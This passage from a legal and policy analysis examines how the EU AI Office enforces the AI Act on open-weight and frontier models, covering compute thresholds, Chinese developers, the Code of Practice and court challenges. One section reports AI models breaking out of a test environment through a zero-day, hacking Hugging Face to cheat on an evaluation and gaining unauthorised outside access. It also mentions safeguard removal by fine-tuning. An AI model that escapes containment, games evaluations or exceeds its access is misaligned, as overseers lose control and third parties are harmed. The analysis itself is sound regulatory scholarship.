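The first row assumes 500 steps of 30,000 tokens each, since researchers have broken many safeguards within several hundred steps. The second uses the amount of text that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. The third assumes that a processor costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. These figures are rough, but even the million-dollar attack would cross the threshold only if its estimate were more than ten times too low. A tool like Heretic needs less compute than any of these attacks because it edits the weights directly.

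People who remove a model's safeguards or train it on dangerous biology therefore don't become providers under this test. They have no duty to notify the Commission, assess the risks or report incidents, even if thousands of people download their version.

If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took to train, the guidelines instead set the line at one third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. The fine-tuning in the first row would still use about 1/370,000 of that.

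A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model crosses the threshold takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. Its documentation, copyright policy and training summary only have to cover the modification. The guidelines state that few modifications are this large at present, but that more are expected in future.

The European Commission defends the test by arguing that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. By this reasoning, the original provider remains responsible for smaller changes. That seems sensible, since thousands of hobbyists could hardly carry out a full risk assessment, but it relies on the original provider carrying one out. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that by September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were based on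 Chinese models. If a Chinese provider ignores the Act, the Commission can't turn to the people who modify its model instead.

The Commission could still argue that a company selling an uncensored version of K3 is a provider, because one third is only an indicative test and removing safeguards can change a model's systemic risk significantly without much compute. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed one third. A company that had relied on this would have a strong complaint if the Commission changed its position without warning. A hobbyist who gives away a modified model has a simpler defence, because placing a model on the market requires a commercial activity.

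The test also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run used about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If another company trained the model further with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the total would exceed the 10^25 threshold, but the company would have used only about 5% of the original compute. Under the guidelines, that company wouldn't be a provider, and DeepSeek wouldn't have made the version that crossed the threshold. It isn't clear who, if anyone, would have to notify the Commission.

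### What Chinese developers have done

No Chinese company was among the early signatories of the Code of Practice, according to TechInformed. None had therefore committed to sending the Office a Framework or a Model Report.

A year later, Chinese model developers were also missing from the roughly 190 signatories of a separate EU code, on marking AI-generated content. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, names the computer maker Lenovo as the only Chinese-funded signatory that published coverage had singled out. It suggests that if developers sign EU codes and promote their open weights in Europe, China might restrict the export of frontier models sooner, but if they stay away, they face closer scrutiny in the EU. This motive is plausible, but the commentary cites no statement from a developer to support it.

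According to the same commentary, the systemic-risk duties start at around 70 billion parameters. That is wrong, since DeepSeek-V3 is far larger and still falls below the compute threshold. Some Chinese developers may be getting poor advice about which of their models the Act covers.

The AI Office has been closely monitoring at least one foreign provider, DeepSeek, over government surveillance, military uses and misuse by criminals and other malicious actors, according to an internal document described in MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. In 2025 Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", and pointed out that the Office can designate models based on capability (Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*).

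Monitoring a company doesn't require contact with it, and there is little public evidence of contact. In August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It wrote to developers that hadn't published a summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. Some may well be Chinese, given how many companies received the letter, but the Commission didn't name them. Press reports have named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that received safety questions (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)).

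### Is access to the EU market enough?

The best evidence on how a Chinese developer responds to European regulators comes from data protection law. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. DeepSeek replied that it hadn't entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores and wasn't subject to EU data protection law. The authority found that Italians could still use the chatbot on the web and, two days after its first letter, banned DeepSeek from processing their data. Christakis and Raj report that the ban was still in force a year later, while DeepSeek continued to operate elsewhere.

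Some argue that control over access to wealthy markets gives regulators too little leverage over a company that treats those markets as optional. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after it released R1, when most of the investigations began. On this view, the AI Act mainly binds companies that would have cooperated anyway. Those companies pay for evaluations and answer the Office's letters, while a competitor that ignores the Act avoids the expense and still publishes its weights.

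The same history contains evidence for the opposite view. On 21 May 2025 the Greek authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative, and DeepSeek appointed one a week later. In South Korea, DeepSeek admitted that it had neglected local law, suspended new downloads of its app, made changes and was back in the app stores within ten weeks. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement, which had included ordering a company to destroy AI models. They also note that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1, so some of its failures in Europe may have come from a lack of staff rather than defiance.

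The Greek case suggests that the AI Office should start with a demand that is hard to dispute. It could ask Moonshot to name its representative for K3 before arguing about how much biological risk is acceptable. A developer that wants to sell to European companies also has reasons to comply besides fines, since a bank or manufacturer will probably want documentation before it builds on a model.

But these cases concerned a chatbot that DeepSeek ran itself, and the threat of losing market access puts less pressure on developers of open-weight models. If the Commission drove a developer's hosted service out of the EU, European companies could still run the downloaded model, and the developer would lose little income from those companies if it had given the weights away. Acting against these models would also hurt European companies that had come to depend on them, so the Commission might hesitate.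 Huxiu describes European companies moving to Chinese models because they are cheap and because nobody abroad can switch off a model that runs on a company's own hardware. An Estonian company called Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by switching to DeepSeek-V3.

Market access is therefore probably enough to get developers that sell services in the EU, particularly large groups such as Alibaba, to provide documents, appoint a representative and cooperate to some extent. It is much less likely to stop a release, because this kind of pressure has taken from a week to more than a year, and a developer in Beijing can publish its weights in an afternoon. The Chinese government could stop a release much more easily. If it does restrict exports of frontier models, it may have more influence than the AI Office over which Chinese weights reach Europe.

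## How has the AI Office used its authority so far, and does signing the Code matter?

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office has publicly used only the mildest one, the power to request information. As of early December 2026, the Commission didn't appear to have announced any model evaluation, request for measures, interim order or fine. The two companies it has named, OpenAI and Anthropic, came under scrutiny over incidents with closed models. It hasn't named most of the other companies it wrote to, so some of its requests may well concern open-weight models.

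### The first requests

Two days before the powers took effect, Borak (2026) wrote in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the Office would probably begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security. The requests of 24 August, titled "Simple request for information", largely fit that description. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about Article 55.

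Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release. In October she added that the Office had asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of, and that it had sent the requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

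The questions about theft and monitoring suit closed models better. The question about outside evaluation is more useful for an open release, because the answer could show whether an independent evaluator had tried fine-tuning the model before the public could.

Euractiv asked five companies whether the Commission had contacted them. None replied immediately, including Meta and Mistral AI, which both publish weights.

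Euractiv also reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. This is gentler than the Act requires, since Article 91 already obliges a provider to answer the first request. Two rounds do little harm if the model stays on the developer's servers. But a developer that plans to publish weights in three weeks could ignore the first request and upload the files before the second arrived. For planned open releases, the Office should probably treat silence after the first deadline as a breach.

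### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Office's most prominent case began before it had any enforcement powers. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, including its flagship, Sol, broke out of the test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) explains that they reached the internet through a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's makers) in another company's program. They then hacked into Hugging Face's production systems to cheat on the evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

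The UN Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up, examined the OpenAI incident. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) identifies the lack of basic cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

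The Office learned of the break-in from OpenAI, which also disclosed it publicly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not require companies to report future ones. The Act's definition of a serious incident depends largely on harm, so a model that escaped and damaged nothing might not meet it, even though the escape would be an important warning.

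On 31 July senior Commission officials responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Office documents. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests in October.

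In *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the European Commission says it wanted to know about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. The Act's scientific panel contributed questions. The Commission also wanted information on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

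These questions suggest that the Office had very little independent knowledge of what happened inside the labs. About three months after the break-in, it still had to ask the companies how many other escapes there had been. But the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer to a formal request, which makes it risky to leave one out.

With an open-weight model, the Office might not know whom to ask about an incident. OpenAI could investigate its own test environment, but if someone's private copy of Kimi K3 broke into a company's systems, Moonshot AI would have no record of it. The person running the copy might have no duty to report anything, so the Office would depend mostly on the victim's evidence.

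### A first formal case?

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The legal dispute is about the Act's exclusion for research and testing in Article 2(8). Lawyers told the press that this exclusion covers the incidents because both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

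Neither case involves open weights, but the outcome would matter a good deal for them. The same exclusion is the main obstacle to stopping a release before the developer uploads the weights, so a ruling that the duty to assess risks applies during internal testing would give the Commission a much firmer basis for an order to block the release.

Even a win in court might not settle the matter for every developer. OpenAI and Anthropic already had other models on the market when the incidents happened, so a court could hold them to a provider's duties without deciding whether a company preparing its first release has any.

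### What are technical compliance dialogues?

The Office still prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues. In these, a provider tells the Office how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks, and the Office answers questions and presses for improvements. The European Commission expected the dialogues to continue after August 2026, perhaps more intensively. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

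Dialogue with the Commission can take the place of a formal request. Virkkunen said the August requests didn't go to every provider because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them.

The structured dialogue in Articles 92 and 93 can precede a formal evaluation or end in binding commitments, but a technical compliance dialogue has no such legal result. A provider that gave a misleading answer in a technical dialogue might also escape a fine, since the Act's penalty for false information seems to depend on a formal request. Because these talks are private, outsiders cannot tell whether the Office has persuaded a developer to fix a serious problem or has only heard a presentation.

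If a developer cooperates, a dialogue may be the Office's best way to influence an open release. The Office doesn't have to consult the AI Board or write a reasoned decision first, so it could raise a concern within days of seeing a test result. The developer could then run another fine-tuning test or host the model for longer before publishing the weights.

But a dialogue can't stop a developer from uploading a model's weights, and one that wanted to publish regardless could keep talking until release day and lose nothing. The Office should therefore follow up with a formal request, or prepare an interim order, if a developer won't give it a release date or share its safety tests.

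Others are pressing for a firmer approach. The European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have both called for strong enforcement of AI rules, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. Uuk reports that in November three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. They wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests by using the rest of its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

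### What a signature changes

Under Article 55(2) of the Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signing the Code doesn't change a provider's duties under Article 55, and not signing isn't itself a breach.

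The Code of Practice does not create a presumption of compliance, because the 2026 amendment rules one out in its recitals. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) overstates the Code's effect by saying that it does.

Signing may make a larger difference in practice. Lawfare explains that the Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust, while other providers should expect to receive more information requests and supply more detail. The Commission suggests that providers outside the Code compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, so even a company that refuses to sign may end up using the Code as a checklist.

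The table shows the positions of some well-known developers when the first list of signatories came out in August 2025. Some of these positions may have changed since.

| Developer | Position on the Code | Publishes weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Signed | Yes, for many models |
| OpenAI | Signed | Some, such as gpt-oss |
| Google | Signed | Some, such as Gemma |
| Microsoft | Signed | Some, such as Phi |
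| IBM | Signed | Yes, the Granite models |
| Amazon | Signed | Not for its main models |
| Anthropic | Signed | No |
| xAI | Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | Some older Grok models |
| Meta | Refused | Yes, the Llama models |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba | Not among the early signatories | Yes |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, supported the safety chapter but called the copyright rules an overreach. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the duties on documentation and copyright.

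Meta's reasons were broader. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe. He didn't single out the rules' effect on open weights.

The claim that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, for instance, and the Code normally adds that independent outsiders must do it. The complaint about uncertainty is less convincing, because a company that doesn't sign the Code has to work out for itself what the Commission will accept as adequate.

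### Has signing made a difference?

There is little evidence yet that signatories get easier treatment. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and both received formal questions after the Office found their voluntary answers inadequate. That seems right, since a promise of more trust should not prevent formal questions after a model breaks into another company's servers. Virkkunen attributed the choice of recipients in August to how closely the Commission had been talking to each provider, not to who had signed. Signatories probably talk to the Office more, so the effect of signing is hard to separate from the effect of closer contact.

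Signing also doesn't guarantee that the Office learns much. Martino Lena argues that a signatory can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little, because the Code lets providers decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Lena cites OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra as an example. OpenAI counted the model's refusals during capability tests as successes, on the assumption that it could have done the tasks. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, but another company could choose differently and report a lower capability for the same model.

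Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish its own list of the points where developers make such judgements, and that each developer state what it decided at each one. This would suit open releases because the Office could compare, for example, how much money and skill each developer, when fine-tuning its model, assumed an attacker would have, and notice if one had assumed far less than the others.

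For open weights, signing probably matters most because it makes the Code's deadlines for the Framework and the Model Report apply. No Chinese developer was among the early signatories, so the Office may receive the least information about many of the releases it can't reverse.

### Can 36 people do this?

The unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan. Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure of over 40 for the AI safety unit, perhaps because the counts come from different dates. The leaders of the group that drafted the Code's safety chapter had assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. That would mean about two to seven of the 36 staff for each provider, including those who handle complaints, write requests and prepare cases.

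This might be enough to hold dialogues with a handful of companies that cooperate, but it looks small for testing several models at once, especially if two formal investigations open over the winter. Lawfare adds that even fewer qualified independent evaluators are available, and that the 2026 amendment gave the Office more AI systems to supervise. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for general-purpose models, which would more than quadruple the unit, but only by 2030.

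The Office saves some time with open-weight models once it can download them. But fine-tuning attacks need skilled people and a lot of computing power, and the Office would often have to finish an evaluation within weeks to influence a release.

The Office is trying to bring in outside expertise. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The adviser is presumably Professor Abate. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes Abate's work on the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems. The scientific panel, whose members took up their posts in June, first met in person on 23 November, when it was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, biological and other weapons, and loss of control.

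In January 2027 the Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to suggest who should qualify as an evaluator, whether evaluators should see training data and internal-only models, and what they may publish. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has gone further by proposing to place EU safety teams inside the labs.

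Embedded evaluators could be particularly useful for open releases because they might see a model, and hear about plans to publish it, months before the upload. But the workshop is still about basic questions, so embedded evaluation is unlikely to be routine soon. A developer in Beijing may also be much less willing to host EU evaluators than one with a large European business.

According to the letter to EU leaders, another weakness is that providers' most demanding duties depend largely on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Verifying compute could determine whether the heavier duties apply at all to a model as close to the compute threshold as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. People can test the published weights, but they can't tell from them how many tokens DeepSeek used in training.

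### How does this compare with the Digital Services Act?

The Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act is the closest precedent. The rules for very large platforms began to apply in late August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, that December. It later opened others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None led to a fine in the first year, but Lawfare argues that the cases made companies take the law more seriously.

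If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January, it will have taken four or five months, about as long as it took with X. By that comparison, it is too early to call the AI Office slow. The Office had already held a year of dialogues when its powers began, which should have helped. But Lawfare points out that the team enforcing the platform law was larger and could draw on years of experience with competition cases.

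Slow enforcement would be a bigger problem for open-weight models than it was for X. The Commission first fined X in December 2025, about two years after opening its case, but X was still running its platform, so the Commission could still make it change how the platform worked. If a case against an open-weight developer took as long, people would have been copying and retraining the model for two years, and most users would probably have moved on to its successors.

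## What could a provider challenge in court?

A provider can ask the EU courts in Luxembourg to annul most binding decisions the Commission takes under the AI Act. No such case seemed to be public in early December 2026, but older cases about competition law and online platforms give a fairly good idea of what to expect. A court case looks much more useful against a fine than against an order not to publish weights, because the order would normally stay in force for the months or years the case took.

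### The route through the courts

A provider can challenge a Commission decision by bringing an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). It normally has two months and ten days from receiving the decision to file with the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. It can argue, for instance, that the Commission lacked the power to act, misread the law or broke an essential procedural rule. If the provider wins, the decision is void. The losing side then has two months and ten days to appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release about two platform cases.

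The courts have wider powers over fines. Under Article 101(5) of the AI Act, they have "unlimited jurisdiction" and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Article 261 TFEU allows EU laws to grant such jurisdiction. A provider that challenged a fine of €5 million could therefore, in theory, end up owing €8 million.

The courts can't rewrite a restriction in the same way. If the Commission banned a release and the General Court thought three months of hosted access would have been enough, it could annul the ban, but the Commission would have to write the milder order.

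### Which acts are open to challenge?

The leading case is the Court of Justice's *International Business Machines Corporation v Commission of the European Communities* (1981). After investigating IBM's sales practices for several years, the Commission told IBM it was opening proceedings and sent it a list of objections. IBM sued immediately and lost. The Court held that a company can challenge a measure that has binding legal effects and clearly changes its legal position, whatever the measure is called. The company can't separately challenge a step that only prepares a later decision, but it can raise any defects in that step when it challenges the decision itself.

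The table applies this test to the Commission's main powers over models.

| Act | Open to challenge? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designating a model as posing systemic risk | Yes | It imposes the Article 55 duties |
| Rejecting a provider's arguments against classification | Very likely | It settles that the duties continue |
| Requesting information | Probably | The provider must answer or risk a fine |
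| Deciding to request access to a model | Yes | The provider must give access or risk a fine |
| Requesting a restriction, withdrawal or recall | Probably | Refusing is a ground for a fine |
| Ordering interim measures | Yes | The order is a binding decision |
| Opening proceedings or sending preliminary findings | No | These steps prepare a later decision |
| Making comments in a technical compliance dialogue | No | They have no legal effect |
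| Imposing a fine | Yes | The courts can also change the amount |

A request for measures under Article 93 is the hardest of these to classify. The Commission could argue that it is only an invitation, which the provider can refuse and then dispute if a fine follows. EU courts don't review mere recommendations, according to a case summary on the legal research site Lexploria.

An Article 93 request is very different from a recommendation because a provider can be fined simply for refusing it. In the IBM case, the Court contrasted the Commission's objections with a notice under the old competition rules that removed a company's protection against fines. A request to withdraw Kimi K3 would have a similar effect, since it would give the Commission a new ground for fining Moonshot AI if the download page stayed up. A court would therefore probably agree to review the request. Otherwise, Moonshot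 would have to risk a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover to find out whether the request was lawful.

The AI Office's "simple" requests for information of August 2026 raise a smaller version of this problem. In competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request, so it has nothing to challenge. A provider can't decline a request under Article 91, so the label "simple" shouldn't prevent a challenge under the IBM test. Still, few providers would find it worthwhile to sue over such a request.

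The Commission is reportedly preparing investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the IBM judgment, neither company could challenge the opening of proceedings, unless perhaps the decision to open them lacked "even the appearance of legality". The Court mentioned that exception without deciding whether it exists. The companies would have to wait for a binding decision before asking a court whether Article 2(8) excludes incidents during internal tests, so open-weight developers could wait years for the answer.

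### Can anyone else sue?

The company that receives a decision can challenge it, wherever the company is based. Everyone else must show that the decision is of "direct and individual concern" to them. Direct concern means that the decision itself changes their legal position. The Court of Justice defined individual concern in Plaumann v Commission (1963), where a German importer of clementines challenged a Commission decision about import duties. The importer lost because anyone could start importing clementines at any time, so the decision did not single it out as it would an addressee.

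If the Commission requested a recall of Kimi K3, a start-up that had built a product on the model would probably fail both parts of the test, individual concern and direct concern. Anyone can download K3 and build on it, just as anyone could import clementines in *Plaumann*. A request addressed to Moonshot also doesn't make the start-up's copy illegal, so it doesn't change the start-up's legal position, even if its customers leave. A company with an exclusive contract for a closed model might do better, because it would lose access that nobody else had.

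Hugging Face would have a similar problem challenging a request addressed to Moonshot. If an authority ordered Hugging Face itself to remove copies, Hugging Face could challenge that order as its addressee.

If Moonshot sued, the start-up could still apply to join the case in support of Moonshot. If a national authority acted against the start-up's product, it could also sue in a national court, which can refer questions about EU law to the Court of Justice. But if Moonshot decided that the EU market wasn't worth a lawsuit, quite possibly nobody would contest the recall, however many European companies used the model.

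### Rights before a decision

Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, with any necessary changes (Mishcon's *Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*). Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, send it to the company without delay and explain how and by when the company can challenge it (text reproduced in *Procedural rights of economic operators*, 2019). The authority must give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

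CCIA Europe complains that a provider would have no right to be heard about an interim order. Two provisions partly address this: Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation allows such orders only in urgent cases, and Article 94 should then guarantee a hearing after the order. The Commission would probably use the exception for urgent cases when a model's weights are unpublished, since the provider could easily upload them within 10 working days.

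A provider facing a fine has more detailed rights. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Implementing Regulation limits the reply to 50 pages, not counting annexes with evidence. The provider can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file, and they can't share it with the provider.

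This could be a problem in a dispute about a model's capabilities. An engineer who trained the model might quickly see why a test result was misleading, for example because the evaluators used the wrong settings, but might not be allowed to read the full test report. The outside experts have one week to request a version that the provider can see. However, few people should have access to a report on how someone made a model help with a biological weapon.

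Even the outside experts cannot see some papers, including the internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel. A provider might therefore learn what an alert from the panel claimed without learning how many members had doubts about it.

These rights to see the file begin only when the Commission sends preliminary findings for a fine. The Implementing Regulation grants no equivalent access to a provider asked to withdraw a model or ordered not to release one, although these measures affect the release of weights most. The provider could rely on the general right to see one's file in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, but it might have to argue for access while the order was in force.

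### How closely do judges examine technical evidence?

EU judges interpret the law for themselves, but when they review complex technical assessments, they mostly look for manifest errors. In Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002), the General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed without asking whether it would have imposed the ban itself. A scientific committee had advised that the antibiotic posed no immediate risk. The court held that a regulator can't act on a purely hypothetical risk but doesn't have to wait until science has fully established the danger.

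Commission v Tetra Laval (2005) shows that this caution has limits. The Commission had blocked a merger between a maker of drinks cartons and a maker of bottling machines, based on a forecast of how the merged company would behave. The Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the relevant data, and whether it can support the conclusion. It considered these checks particularly important for forecasts, where cause and effect are hard to see.

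An order to stop an open-weight release would also depend on a forecast. Suppose the Commission found that a fine-tuned version of a model scored well on a multiple-choice biology test and concluded that publishing the weights could lead to an attack. The provider could argue that the test measured knowledge rather than the ability to guide laboratory work, that the evaluators hadn't compared the model with those already available, or that few attackers could afford to run it. A court wouldn't decide which side's scientists were right, but it might well annul a decision that ignored all three points.

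If the Commission had addressed these points and explained its view, the provider would have a much harder case. The provider could still repeat the Commission's tests on its own copy of the weights and show the court that the results were wrong. It couldn't win by pointing out that nothing bad had happened since, because the court assesses a decision on the facts as they stood when the Commission took it.

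A provider's best arguments may be legal ones, because the courts decide questions of law for themselves. These would include whether Article 93 allows the Commission to require a model's withdrawal without an infringement, and whether the duty to reduce risks applies before release. The courts would also decide whether a restriction was proportionate, but they give the Commission more discretion where that depends on technical judgement.

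### Would a judge suspend an order?

Suing doesn't suspend the decision. The provider has to apply for suspension separately, and the President of the General Court decides. In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the President said that an applicant must show that its case looks reasonable at first sight and that, without a suspension, it will suffer serious and irreparable harm before the main judgment. The President rejects an application that fails either condition, and also weighs the competing interests where necessary.

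ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, applied to suspend part of its designation as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on competition in digital markets. The application failed 81 days later. ByteDance argued that it would have to reveal how TikTok profiles its users. The court's President replied that only the Commission and the European Data Protection Board would receive the full description, and that ByteDance could leave its secrets out of the public summary. ByteDance also argued that limits on combining user data would keep it out of another market, but admitted that it couldn't quantify the damage. According to IRIS Merlin's *CJEU*, a summary of the order, ByteDance hadn't claimed that its financial loss would be serious and irreparable.

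This reasoning would make it hard to suspend a decision requesting access to a model's weights. A provider could point out that leaked weights can never be recovered, which is more convincing as irreparable harm than the harm ByteDance claimed. But Commission officials and their appointed experts must keep the weights confidential, so the provider would need specific evidence that their security was poor.

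An order not to publish weights would mostly cause a provider delay and financial loss. EU judges usually regard financial loss as reparable unless it threatens the company's survival. A small lab with a single model might be able to show such a threat, but Alibaba could not.

Before suspending an order that blocks a release, the judge would also have to weigh the lab's interest against the public's. If the order were suspended for even a day, the lab could upload the weights. The case would then be largely pointless, because the Commission could not get them back even if it won. A judge who saw credible evidence of a serious danger would almost certainly leave the order in place.

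In *IMS Health Inc. v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), the President of the Court of First Instance suspended an urgent interim order from the Commission that required a company selling pharmaceutical data to license its system for organising the data to competitors. That precedent doesn't help a provider much before a release. The suspension kept things as they were until the judges could examine the case, but an order to keep weights unpublished would itself keep things as they were.

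A provider might have a better chance of winning a suspension after it has released the model. If thousands of people already had copies, suspending a request to take down the download page would add less to the risk, and the judge could give more weight to the provider's losses. The Commission would reply that each further day of downloads did harm, but it would have to show that people who hadn't yet downloaded the model posed a greater risk than those who had.

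Without a suspension, a provider has to wait for the main judgment. The General Court agreed to hear ByteDance's case against its designation under a faster procedure and dismissed it after eight months, according to Lawyers Week's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance*. TikTok's case about a fee under the Digital Services Act followed the ordinary procedure and took until September 2025, more than 21 months after the Commission's decision. A provider that won after 21 months could publish its model, but few people would probably still want it. The provider could claim damages, but only if the Commission's breach of the law was sufficiently serious, and companies seldom win such claims.

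### Is the power to order interim measures valid?

A provider challenging an interim order could also argue that the underlying rule in the Implementing Regulation is unlawful. The time limit for challenging the regulation directly has passed, but Article 277 TFEU lets a company make this argument when it challenges a decision based on the regulation.

A provider could argue that Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation goes beyond what the AI Act allows the Commission to regulate. The regulation relies on two provisions of the Act. Article 92(6) covers the arrangements for evaluating models, and Article 101(6) covers "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. A power to keep a model off the market doesn't look like a detail of either. Article 5(3) also applies only before fining proceedings open, so it is hard to describe as an arrangement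 for those proceedings. The regulation's recitals give reasons for its rules on evaluations, hearings, file access and time limits, but not for its interim measures.

Legislators have expressly granted the power to impose interim measures in other laws. Article 70 of the Digital Services Act allows them against large platforms in similar terms to Article 5(3), and the Digital Markets Act and the main regulation on enforcing competition law have similar provisions. The AI Act has nothing comparable for models. When legislators gave the Commission new powers over AI systems on 8 July 2026, they put them in the Act itself, as *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes. The Commission adopted Article 5(3) twelve days later. Its draft had already included the power, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*,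 so legislators could have added it to the Act but did not.

The Court of Justice has also limited what legislators can leave to such secondary rules. In Parliament v Council (2012), a case about sea border patrols, it held that some powers interfere with people's rights so seriously that the legislature must grant them itself. The powers in that case included stopping people and seizing ships. Delaying a software release is much less drastic, but it still restricts a company's freedom to do business.

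The General Court recently enforced such limits against the Commission. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), TikTok challenged the fee it was charged for supervision under the Digital Services Act. The fee depended on the number of users, which the Commission had estimated with a method attached to its fee decisions. The court accepted the use of a common method but held that the law required the Commission to adopt it in a delegated act. By putting the method in implementing decisions instead, the Commission had avoided scrutiny by the Parliament and the Council. The court annulled TikTok's fee and, in a parallel case, Meta's.

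The parallel with Article 5(3) is imperfect because the AI Act does call for an implementing regulation, so the Commission chose the right kind of act, and a committee of Member State representatives approved it. The objection to Article 5(3) is that its content goes beyond what the Act allows. The Commission has also appealed against both of the General Court's fee judgments (MLex, *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission*, 2026), so they may be overturned.

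The best argument for Article 5(3) comes from the Court of Justice's *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). Camera Care, a shop, complained that the camera maker Hasselblad had stopped supplying it, and asked the Commission for an urgent order. The Commission said it had no legal basis for one because the competition rules of the time didn't mention interim measures. The Court disagreed, reasoning that the Commission's power to end infringements included any temporary measures it needed to keep its final decision from becoming "ineffectual or even illusory".

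This reasoning fits open weights closely. The AI Act allows the Commission to restrict a model's availability, but a provider can make a later restriction nearly useless by publishing the weights during the investigation. On this view, the interim power was already implicit in the Act, and Article 5(3) only sets out the conditions for using it.

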